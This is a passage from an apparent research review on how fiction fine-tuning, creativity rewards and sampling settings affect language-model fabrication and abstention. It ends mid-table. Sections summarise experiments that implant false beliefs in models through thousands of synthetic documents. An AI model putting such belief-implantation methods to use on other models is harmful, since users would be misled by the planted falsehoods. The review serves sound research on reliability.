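Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss across a wider range of questions, including some with false premises and some whose answers nobody knows. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average and often invented the missing details. They also expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem has no solution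 and still fail to say so.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on preferences between replies tended to make the model abstain more, except on questions that lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then made it abstain less. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more when given an instruction describing when to do so. The operator of a fiction service could therefore restore some abstention without retraining, although an instruction to stay in character might counteract the effect.

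These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later reasoning models, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, can abstain much more.

Developers could adapt Song and colleagues' remedy for fiction. When training a model to stop refusing violent scenes, they could add factual questions that the model can't answer and reward it for saying that it doesn't know. They would also need to include factual questions that it can answer, or the model might learn to say "I don't know" whenever a novelist asks about the real world.

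## What fine-tuning on fiction can do to factual recall

Fiction-tuned models learn from novels, short stories and role-play sessions, which are full of people and events that exist nowhere else. Learning these details could make a model forget real facts, which would widen its knowledge gap. It could also teach the model to supply details even when it doesn't know them, which would raise its guess rate. Researchers have produced both effects by fine-tuning models on factual questions. Nobody seems to have published a test of factual recall before and after training on novels, so applying these results to fiction is an inference.

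### How new facts damage old ones

In fine-tuning, a program compares the model's predictions with an example text and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. The same weights store what the model learned in pretraining, so adjusting them to fit a new fact can disturb an old one.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed this with PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first worked out which facts the model knew by asking each question, such as where a certain town is, with ten different prompts. A fact counted as well known if the model's most probable answer was right with all ten prompts, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even in 16 random samples per prompt.

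They then fine-tuned the model on facts of one kind and tested it on questions outside the training set. They measured accuracy when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after five to ten passes through the training set, and again after 50 passes.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, at the peak | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
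|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on facts the model already knew well did almost no harm, however long it lasted. Training on unknown facts did much more harm, but mostly late, because the model learned those facts slowly. By the end, it was wrong about nearly half of the facts it had known well.

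In training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy followed a simple formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned to answer. If half the facts in the training set are unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones (K = 0.5, U = 0.05) should score about 40.1%. Once it has learned them all (K = 0.5, U = 0.5), it should score 36.4%. A developer can avoid most of this loss by stopping training early or by removing the unknown facts.

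The damage also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training set, although the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 for those questions, compared with −8.3 for the kinds that were. This matters for fiction because a novel contains few statements written like quiz answers.

All the new facts in this experiment were real. Gekhman and colleagues considered using fake ones but worried that these might affect the model differently, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning on invented people and places would do.

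### Invented names that resemble real ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on small open models and then tried invented facts. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested the models on known facts held out of training. In their main model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left the unknown facts out, so the loss came from the new facts and not from fine-tuning itself.

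The invented facts assigned made-up places to real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the made-up places had names built from real ones, but by no more than four when they had random identifiers.

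The researchers also made partly realistic names. Before training, they measured how closely the model's internal patterns for each kind of name matched its patterns for real cities.

| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities (1 = identical) | Accuracy lost after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
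| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links the internal pattern for each name to an answer. Similar names have overlapping patterns, so a change to one link leaks into others. In simplified form:

push on an old fact = learning rate × effect of the new answer × overlap between the two names

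Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. The model gives the wrong country for Milan once Greece scores higher than Italy. Each new fact adds another push, so the interference grows with the number of new facts and with their average squared overlap with the old one. An old fact is safer if its correct answer started with a much higher score than the alternatives.

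The earlier results don't clearly show that models lose weakly learned facts first, such as minor historical details, although this last point suggests they would. In Gekhman and colleagues' models trained on unknown facts, accuracy fell between its peak and the end of training by 42% of its starting value for well-known facts and by 31% for facts the model had sometimes answered correctly.

Anna Veldkamp, the invented nurse at Waterloo, has a name much more like Bergadena than like a random identifier. If the theory applies to people as well as places, fine-tuning on thousands of such characters could interfere with what the model knows about real people with similar names.

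### A way to learn new facts without forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is called self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format of the task, and save a copy. They then train on everything, but penalise the model when its probabilities drift from those of the saved copy:

total loss = error on the training text + λ × difference from the saved copy

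The penalty uses only the current training examples, so a developer doesn't need the original pretraining text. With λ set to 1, accuracy on the held-out facts fell only about two points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before.

Another remedy is to prevent the model from storing new facts. To do this, the researchers updated only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

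| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 95% | 78% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary training | 91% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the training set | none offered | 96% |

LoRA did not solve the problem, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on, which takes less computation. Across several settings of LoRA and other methods that restrict changes to the weights, final accuracy was between 78% and 84%. Developers who choose LoRA for a fiction model because it changes so little could therefore still damage the model's recall.

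Lists of isolated facts are an extreme kind of training data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, in which facts came up only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts rose at first, then fell 7.4 points from its peak, finishing 2.6 points below the original model. With self-distillation, it finished 3.1 points above the original, and another model rated the replies slightly higher than those from ordinary training. The smaller loss from instruction training is probably a better guide than the loss from fact lists to what a mixed set of stories would do, though instructions are not fiction either.

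*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged models' recall of facts about people from pretraining, while they learned the new facts more slowly. Mixing some of the old facts back into the training set only partly prevented the loss.

### Learning to answer without knowing

Forgetting accounts for errors about facts the model once knew, but a different process governs how it answers when it never knew the fact. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model learns a default response to unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning set.

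When a model lacks the information to predict the right answer, it can still reduce its training error by predicting the kind of answer that usually follows such questions, which Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess". If the training examples answer every unfamiliar question with a confident name, the model learns to do the same by default, whereas examples that answer "I don't know" teach it to abstain.

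They tested this by training three versions of Llama 2 7B, an older open model, on trivia questions. The first was given the correct answer to every question. The second was given correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The third was given just as many "I don't know" answers, but regardless of whether the questions were familiar.

As test questions became less familiar, the version trained only on correct answers made more errors. Every answer it had seen was true, but it had learned to give an answer even when it had no information. The version trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. The version trained with those answers spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions abstained about equally often on both. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" therefore helps only if the training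 examples use the phrase for questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

A multiple-choice test made the imitation easier to see. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model learned to choose B or C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, in line with the results of Wei and colleagues.

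Kaplan and colleagues argue against imitation as an explanation of forgetting, because their random identifiers gave the model just as much practice at answering unfamiliar questions but did little damage. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who measured answers to questions the model had never been able to answer. Forgetting widens the knowledge gap, while imitation changes the guess rate. A made-up example shows how they combine:

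| After training on fiction | Knowledge gap | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| The model forgets a tenth of what it knew | 46% | 50% | 23% |
| The model guesses more often | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Both | 46% | 80% | 37% |

Fine-tuning on stories could make a model guess more often, because narrators constantly supply details and almost never say they don't know something. A narrator gives the colonel's name, the colour of his horse and the hour of the charge, none of which the model can know in advance. When a model trains on such text, its best default is to state a detail even if it doesn't know the right one. Rewarding the model for declining to answer could counteract this.

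### True text can also do harm

The damage comes from text being unfamiliar rather than false, so a developer can't avoid it just by choosing accurate material. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this with longer writing, including plot summaries of books and films. The researchers trained three older open models on one set of titles and asked them about others. A checking program then compared the claims in each answer with Wikipedia's plot summary.

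The researchers trained some versions of the model on the Wikipedia summaries and others on summaries that the model had written, errors included. For one version in the second group, they kept only the claims that the model seemed to treat as true, according to a small classifier applied to its internal activity. All the training texts for a given title contained the same number of claims.

| Model | No further training | Trained on Wikipedia summaries | Trained on its own summaries, claims chosen at random | Trained on its own summaries, claims it seemed to believe |
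|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 34% | 52% | 71% |
| Gemma 7B | 29% | 21% | 35% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 26% | 51% | 59% |

The figures are the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Training on accurate summaries from Wikipedia made two of the three models less accurate, and all three were more accurate when trained on their own summaries instead. Part of the gain over the untrained models came from the trained models writing much shorter answers and sometimes declining to answer. Length can't explain why the Wikipedia summaries did worse than the models' own, since the researchers matched the length of the two sets.

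This experiment resembles training a model on fictional canon. A developer who wants a model to know one series well might train it on accurate plot summaries and end up with a model that invents more facts about other series.

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compares seven existing models that developers had fine-tuned on scientific papers with the general models they came from. The comparison is part of SciFactCheck, a test of 18 models. Each model wrote 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 concepts from five domains, from engineering to the arts and humanities, and then listed references. One score is the share of claims supported by a survey paper on the subject, with a penalty for short answers. The citation score is based on how many of the references exist.

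| General model → scientific model | Supported claims | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.30 → 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.27 → 0.16 |
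| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.37 → 0.23 |

According to the paper's abstract, the scientific models were less reliable on every type of error and in every domain, but the results for the seven individual pairs are more mixed. Citations got worse in all seven. Support for claims fell in five and barely changed in the two SciTulu models. When the researchers checked claims against web searches instead, OpenScholar did better than its original model.

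The citation result is also more trustworthy than the result for supported claims. In a check of 115 references, the automatic citation score agreed with a person 90% of the time. The score for supported claims agreed with people only 61% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other on 72% of claims. The developers also used different methods and data, so the comparison can't show that new facts caused the difference.

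Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that, overall, the scientific models wrote in more confident language while assigning lower probabilities to their own words, though both changes appeared together in only three of the seven pairs. They suggest that fine-tuning taught the models the tone of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. A fiction-tuned model might similarly learn to write with a historical novelist's confidence without learning any history.

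### Text labelled as fiction

Readers know that the claims in a novel, unlike those in a set of trivia answers, are invented. Experiments with labelled documents suggest that developers can't simply mark stories as fiction and expect a model to keep them apart from facts.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about invented claims, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In one version, passages before and after each document said that its contents were entirely untrue. The table shows how often the trained model treated the claims as false when asked about them.

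| Subject of the documents | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented people and things | 7% | 12% |

The labels made no consistent difference, and across the four sets the models trained with them rejected the claims only about 9% of the time. Models understand such labels when they read them in a prompt, so the problem is in what training transfers to the weights. Penman suggests that a label may have little influence because it has far fewer tokens than the document. On the online forum LessWrong, gabeorosan reported that naming a fiction author as the source seemed to work better, but later attributed this largely to phrasing.

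Penman proposes solving this with a separate program that alters the weight updates while the model reads. He trained it on examples in which a copy of the model had been told that the text was fictional. Models then flagged new claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even without labels. Preparing the program for one 8-billion-parameter model took about 190 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, and he hasn't tested it on larger models.

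Fine-tuning can make a model present invented claims as true without much effect on its recall of real facts. Short, ordinary fine-tuning on the invented people and things hardly changed the model's answers about the real facts surrounding them. A fiction-tuned model might therefore describe Anna Veldkamp as a real nurse and still give the right date for Waterloo. The longer training on the Sheeran documents may have done more damage. The model trained on labelled documents scored 63% on TruthfulQA, compared with 70% for the original, although this was a single run.

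Models are also more likely to adopt a false claim if it is plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims, mixed with ordinary web pages. Models generally adopted the more plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and defended them under questioning. They also used such claims in other tasks. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F could repeat the error in a recipe or in code for an oven.

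Training instilled obvious falsehoods less firmly. A model trained on a different law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Dragons in a fantasy novel are therefore probably a smaller risk to a model's factual knowledge than a less obvious error, such as ether in a field hospital in 1815.

Novels may do less harm, for two reasons. First, one novel is much less material than 40,000 documents that all support the same claim. Second, the documents in these experiments imitated news reports, encyclopaedia articles and forum discussions, whereas a novel is recognisable as a novel from its first page. Penman cites earlier work suggesting that models give more weight to text that resembles reliable sources, so they may learn to use claims from fiction only in fiction. Researchers could test this with the same invented facts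 written once as news and once as a story. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) offers a starting point, with web-style documents about fictional events and questions to check what a model has memorised.

### What this predicts for fiction-tuned models

Novels have most of the features that did harm in these experiments. Their characters are new to the model, have names like those of real people, and recur for hundreds of pages, which gives the model many chances to learn them. Training for many passes on a small collection of books would be riskiest.

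A model can also learn to write well without learning many new facts. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned the format of its task within one or two passes over the training data, before it had stored many new facts, and it could learn the format with most of its weights frozen. Style may take longer to learn than a quiz format, but a developer who stops training early might still get most of the improvement in prose with little loss of factual recall. Much of a novel is also dialogue and description, which may not interfere with stored facts the way a list of places and countries does.

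The closest comparison of models trained with and without novels is in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026). It used two versions of BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and a collection of novels. Fiction improved predictions about people and their identity over the course of a text, but the experiment tested language, not factual recall. Each version was trained on two billion words, so the novels replaced some of the Wikipedia text. A recall test on this pair would have to distinguish facts the second model had forgotten from facts missing from its training text.

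The model that fine-tuning starts from also matters. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes training a model to write whole books, starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant. The developers avoided an assistant because its training encourages truthful and direct answers, while a novel needs liars, unreliable narrators and secrets. This choice makes sense for fiction, but it also skips the stages in which a model tends to learn to abstain, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with Tülu 3. A book-writing model could therefore guess more than an assistant with the same knowledge, even if training on novels did not harm its factual recall.

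The developers also noticed that in historical fiction their model sometimes brought in real people the story didn't need, such as Wellington or Larrey. They describe this as a flaw in the writing, but it also gives the model more chances to get facts wrong.

The developer of the role-play model on FriendliAI's page may have seen some of these effects, but the report is anecdotal, and longer replies alone could have given the same impression.

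## Does tuning for creativity raise fabrication?

Instead of training a model on novels, a developer can make it more creative with reinforcement learning, which rewards the scenes that a person or a judging program prefers. This method teaches few new facts, so it should cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on stories. But some researchers think creativity and fabrication come from the same ability. If they are right, training that strengthens one will also strengthen the other.

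### The claim that one must cost the other

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) presents a mild form of this view. It describes historical cases in which hallucinations led to creative breakthroughs, and recommends generating ideas freely in one phase, then assessing and refining them in a second.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* takes a stronger position. It calls creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds" and expresses the conflict as an equation:

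accuracy + α × creativity = κ

Here κ is the model's total capacity, and α weights creativity relative to accuracy. Suppose α is 0.5, κ is 0.9, and creativity and accuracy both run from 0 to 1. A model with a creativity of 0.4 has an accuracy of 0.7. Raising its creativity to 0.6 lowers its accuracy to 0.6.

The paper assumes this equation and doesn't derive it. A limit on capacity would mean only that the sum can't exceed κ, so a model below the limit could improve in both accuracy and creativity. κ can also differ between models. One with a κ of 1.1 and a creativity of 0.6 would have an accuracy of 0.8, making it more creative and more accurate than the original model in the example.

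The paper also gives α two meanings. In the equation, α determines how much accuracy a model loses as it becomes more creative. Later, α reflects what the task requires, with a low value for medical advice and a high one for fiction. If both meanings held, a model would lose more accuracy for each gain in creativity when writing fiction than when giving medical advice, simply because novelists value creativity more.

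Most of the paper's evidence comes from temperature and similar sampling settings, which leave the model's weights unchanged. The paper also states that models optimised for storytelling make more factual errors, but it gives no figures.

The paper's own account of uncertainty weakens its claim. A model may be unsure of the next word because it lacks a fact, or because many words would do equally well. If a user asks for the year of the first operation under ether and the model doesn't know it, choosing an unlikely word will probably produce a wrong date. If a surgeon in a story turns to his nurse, the model can have him say almost anything without getting a fact wrong. The paper acknowledges that variety in creative writing need not reduce correctness, but says that models have no explicit way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Anthropic's work on familiar names suggests that they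 have at least a rough way to do so.

The paper's other argument, about improvisation, is that a model that produced only text found in its training data would never hallucinate, but would never write anything new either. However, training data contains false statements, so a model could fabricate just by copying. The same paper estimates that 2% to 3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false. A new sentence can also be true, or can describe an invented nurse without making any claim about the real world.

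### How a creative reward could encourage guessing

Tuning for creativity could raise fabrication even if it doesn't have to. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, people who rate replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer replies, even ones with errors, and often miss small factual mistakes.

The paper describes the result of training on such ratings with a formula in which β sets how strongly training favours high scores:

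P(reply | prompt) is proportional to exp(β × reward)

If β is 1 and a judge scores a vivid reply one point higher than a plain one, the trained model will write the vivid reply 2.7 times as often as the plain one. A two-point difference raises this to 7.4 times. Practical methods usually also keep the model close to its original probabilities, which this formula leaves out.

Suppose a model writes two versions of a scene in a field hospital at Waterloo. In the first, the surgeon gives the drummer something for the pain, and in the second, he uncorks a blue bottle of ether from a chemist in Ghent. A judge who scores only the prose will probably prefer the second, and the reward will not penalize the model for including ether about thirty years too early.

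The model also uses the same weights to answer factual questions. If training has made it specific and unhedged in general, it may name a year when asked about ether, where it would once have said that it didn't know. It would then be guessing more often without any change in what it knows.

Tuning for creativity would raise fabrication only if the habit of inventing details carried over from writing scenes to answering questions. That may not happen, because a request for a story looks quite different from a request for a date. But habits can cross subjects. When Song and colleagues used mathematics problems to teach abstention, it spread to factual questions.

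In 2025, in the closest experiment on style, researchers at the University of Oxford trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warmer models made more errors than the originals, so tuning for a manner of speaking can make a model less accurate. But a model trained to be kind may make errors by going along with a user's mistaken belief, whereas one trained to be vivid would be more likely to add wrong details of its own.

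### Are false answers more like stories?

A judge who rewards storytelling could unintentionally favour fabrication if false answers tend to read more like stories than true ones. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) compared how much false and true answers read like stories in three collections of conversational replies. They trained a small model on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not, then scored each reply by the model's estimated probability that it was a story.

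| Collection | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial, written by people | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN, written by people and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval, with hallucinations by ChatGPT | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies had the highest average in every collection. Sui and colleagues conclude that the tendency to fabricate may be closely connected with the ability to tell a coherent story.

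The largest difference is in FaithDial, where people wrote the replies. In HaluEval, the difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the most story-like quarter of the correct replies scored slightly higher than the most story-like quarter of the hallucinated ones. FaithDial's truthful category includes replies labelled "generic" or "uncooperative". These contain little that could be false or that resembles a story, so they may account for part of the difference in FaithDial.

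The story score also only weakly predicts whether a reply is false. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance that a reply is at least partly hallucinated rises from 59% at the lowest possible score to 73% at the highest. A judge who preferred story-like replies would therefore favour fabrication only slightly. The researchers didn't train any model to write more like a storyteller, so their results can't show whether doing so would add errors.

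### Creative connections between real facts

Some creative work depends on facts. A novelist may want a real reason for two historical people to have met, and an unexpected connection is useful only if it is true. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) test whether models can find such connections. Their test set, CREATE, contains 931 requests to connect a real person, gene or chemical compound with something else through a chain of facts. For example, a model has to find different ways to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

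The model produces as many chains as it can. Each chain receives a quality score from 1 to 5, set by its least specific link. Connecting the actor Dakota Johnson to a film through her stepfather is more specific than doing so through a co-star, because she has fewer stepfathers than co-stars. The total score also rewards variety:

score = q₁ + γ × q₂ × d₂ + γ² × q₃ × d₃ + …

Here q is a chain's quality, d is its distance from the most similar chain already counted, and γ reduces the value of later chains. Suppose a model finds three chains with qualities of 4, 3 and 3. The second and third are each 0.8 from the first but only 0.1 from each other. With γ at 0.9, the score is 4 + 2.16 + 0.24 = 6.4. If the best chain contains a false link and the scorer removes it, the score falls to 3 + 0.27 = 3.3.

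Wadhwa and colleagues used both methods to score models released up to April 2026. The table uses a γ of 0.9, and the last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Score with all chains | Score with factual chains only | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.7 | 10.4 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.9 | 9.1 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (highest effort tested) | 15.1 | 10.0 | 34% |
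| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9 | 8.7 | 37% |

The open model gpt-oss-120b ranked above Opus 4.7 when all chains counted, but fell below it when false chains were excluded. GPT-5.5 scored 18.0 with all chains, behind Sonnet 4.6. It moved into first place when only factual chains counted, but its lead over Sonnet 4.6 was too small to be statistically reliable.

Wadhwa and colleagues describe these results as a trade-off between creative usefulness and factuality, but removing chains can't raise a score, so some fall was bound to occur whether or not the two conflict. A better test is whether the models with the highest scores also make the most factual errors. GPT-5 fits that pattern when compared with Sonnet 4.6, because it scored lower with all chains included (15.4) but had a higher share of factual links. Opus 4.7 doesn't fit, because it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 and only 77% of its links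 were factual, compared with 86% of GPT-5's. Gemini 3 Pro was about as factual as Opus 4.7 but scored much higher.

The decreases are probably too large as well. A program based on gpt-oss-120b, one of the models in the test, classified links as true or false. A researcher checked 346 links by searching the web and found that 72 were false. The program's published error rates imply that it marked about 130 of those 346 links as false. These included nearly all the real errors, but about half of the 130 were true.

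CREATE shows that caution can make a model less creative, since a model that leaves out doubtful ideas will sometimes leave out a good one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly partly because it tended to leave out connections that might be false, although the prompt asked for as many valid ones as possible.

In CREATE, asking models to be creative made little difference. With that instruction added, GPT-4.1's score for factual chains rose from 9.4 to 9.9, and GPT-5-mini's stayed at about 8.5. Both models produced slightly more factual chains. But an instruction in a prompt is much weaker than training, and CREATE compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it can't show what would happen to one model if its developer rewarded it for creativity.

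### Does reducing fabrication reduce creativity?

If creativity and fabrication came from the same ability, methods that reduce fabrication should also make a model less creative. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected this result and tested three such methods on older open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

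In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, lists questions that would test it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. In the scene at Waterloo, checking when surgeons began using ether might lead the model to remove the bottle.

Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, changes how the model picks each word. A model processes text through a series of layers, and a program can read a prediction from an early layer as well as from the last one. DoLa favours words that become more probable between the two:

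score of a word = log(probability in the last layer) − log(probability in an early layer)

Suppose the last layer gives "1846" a probability of 40% and "1815" a probability of 30%, while an early layer gives them 10% and 30%. The probability of "1846" has quadrupled, and that of "1815" hasn't changed. If these are the only two candidates, DoLa gives "1846" an 80% chance, up from 57% without it. DoLa considers only words that are reasonably likely in the last layer, because otherwise it could choose an absurd word whose probability rose from almost zero.

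The third method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Here it added three passages from programming tutorials, documentation and solutions.

The researchers measured creativity on two tasks. In the first, models solved 199 programming problems under rules that banned more and more techniques. A solution counted as more original if it used techniques missing from about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In the second task, models revised stories to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The diversity score for a story multiplies three shares:

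diversity = unique word pairs / all word pairs × the same share for three-word sequences × the same share for four-word sequences

The table shows changes relative to the same model without the method. A change of +5% means that a score of 0.40 became 0.42.

| Method | Original techniques in programming | Diversity in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to about +12.5% for LLaMA 1B, +2% to +4% for LLaMA 8B and Qwen 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | About +5% to +8% for LLaMA 1B and 8B, +2% for Mistral 7B |
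| DoLa | Mostly between −2.5% and −0.5% | About −8% at worst for LLaMA 1B, −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | Between about −5% and +3% | Not tested |

Chain of Verification generally raised diversity, DoLa generally lowered it, and retrieval had no consistent effect. None of the methods made much difference to how well the models solved the problems or how well the stories held together and met their constraints. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain of Verification's checking questions lead a model to explore alternatives, and that retrieval did little because the retrieved tutorials didn't match the problems.

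These results don't fit a simple law in which every gain in accuracy reduces creativity. But the researchers measured only creativity and relied on earlier work for the claim that the methods reduce fabrication, so Chain of Verification may not have made these models more accurate. A defender of the equation could also argue that the extra checking raised κ. But if κ can rise whenever both qualities improve, no experiment could contradict the equation.

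The diversity score for stories is also a narrow measure of creativity. It falls when a story repeats phrases, but it doesn't measure whether the plot is original or the characters are interesting. Two stories with equally varied wording get the same score, even if one contains a factual error, such as the use of ether at Waterloo.

The experiment tests whether a model becomes less creative when DoLa makes it more careful, without changing its weights. A developer of fiction models needs to know the reverse, whether training a model to be more creative makes it less careful, so the effects of DoLa don't prove that creative training causes fabrication.

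In another part of the study, closer to the developer's problem, the researchers found that activity in a model's early layers best predicted original programming solutions. DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer, which might explain why it reduced diversity. The researchers then strengthened the five layers most closely associated with originality and weakened the five least associated with it. LLaMA and Qwen became more original without solving fewer problems. The researchers did not ask these altered models factual questions, so the study doesn't show whether the gain in originality brought more fabrication.

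### Ideas that nobody can check

In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unverifiable output by asking models to invent new scientific concepts. They collected 32,400 outputs in three technical fields and 1,080 human judgments. They distinguished "creative synthesis" from "groundless fabrication" by how novel and verifiable the ideas were.

Creative synthesis made up 4.7%, and it appeared across models, fields and ways of generating ideas. In a separate experiment, models came close to some real scientific concepts that researchers published only after the models' cut-off dates. A filter that removed every unsupported idea would therefore have removed a few good ones.

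This supports keeping some unverifiable ideas when someone asks for an invention, such as a new concept, but not tolerating false answers to factual questions, such as a request for a date. The novelist's model can generate the idea that a surgeon might have counted legs in chalk without presenting it as fact.

### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Whether tuning for creativity raises fabrication depends partly on how researchers define creativity. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) asks a model the same question several times and measures the diversity of its correct answers, so false answers add nothing to the score. Other measures reward diverse word sequences, and a false sentence can get the top score on those if its wording is new. Tuning for diverse wording therefore carries a greater risk of fabrication than tuning for diverse correct answers.

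The trade-off is avoidable for answers to direct questions, whichever definition is used. A developer could send requests for scenes to a storytelling model and factual questions to the program that Kalai and colleagues described, which answers from a fixed table or outputs "I don't know". Making the stories more inventive would then add no wrong answers. The stories might still contain ether, because only the answers would come from the table.

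A model uses the same weights to write fiction and to report facts, so training for one could interfere with the other. In Tang and colleagues' test, however, the models that wrote better stories tended to add less unsupported detail. More capable models may be better at both, which would hide any trade-off within each model.

Tuning for creativity has not been proven to raise fabrication. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that rewards a model for better fiction and then counts its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on factual questions. The warmth study makes an increase in errors plausible, and a reward for vivid, unhedged prose would most likely cause it by making the model guess more often. A developer could avoid that reward by having judges check a scene's historical details as well as its style.

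## Sampling settings, story prompts and role-play

In a test of factual knowledge, the model usually gets a short question with no preceding text. A novelist might ask the same question at a higher temperature, after fifty pages of story, while the model is speaking as a character. Each of these differences can produce a false answer even though the weights are the same, and a user could easily blame the model for it.

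### How temperature changes an answer

Temperature, written T, changes the probabilities from which the program picks each token. The program raises every probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and higher ones make it less likely. The formula doesn't work at zero, so programs pick the most likely token every time.

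Suppose a user asks when the surgeon Larrey died. The correct year is 1842, but the model also assigns some probability to 1852 and 1832. The table shows two made-up cases and treats each year as a single token.

| Case | Temperature | 1842 (true) | 1852 | 1832 | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
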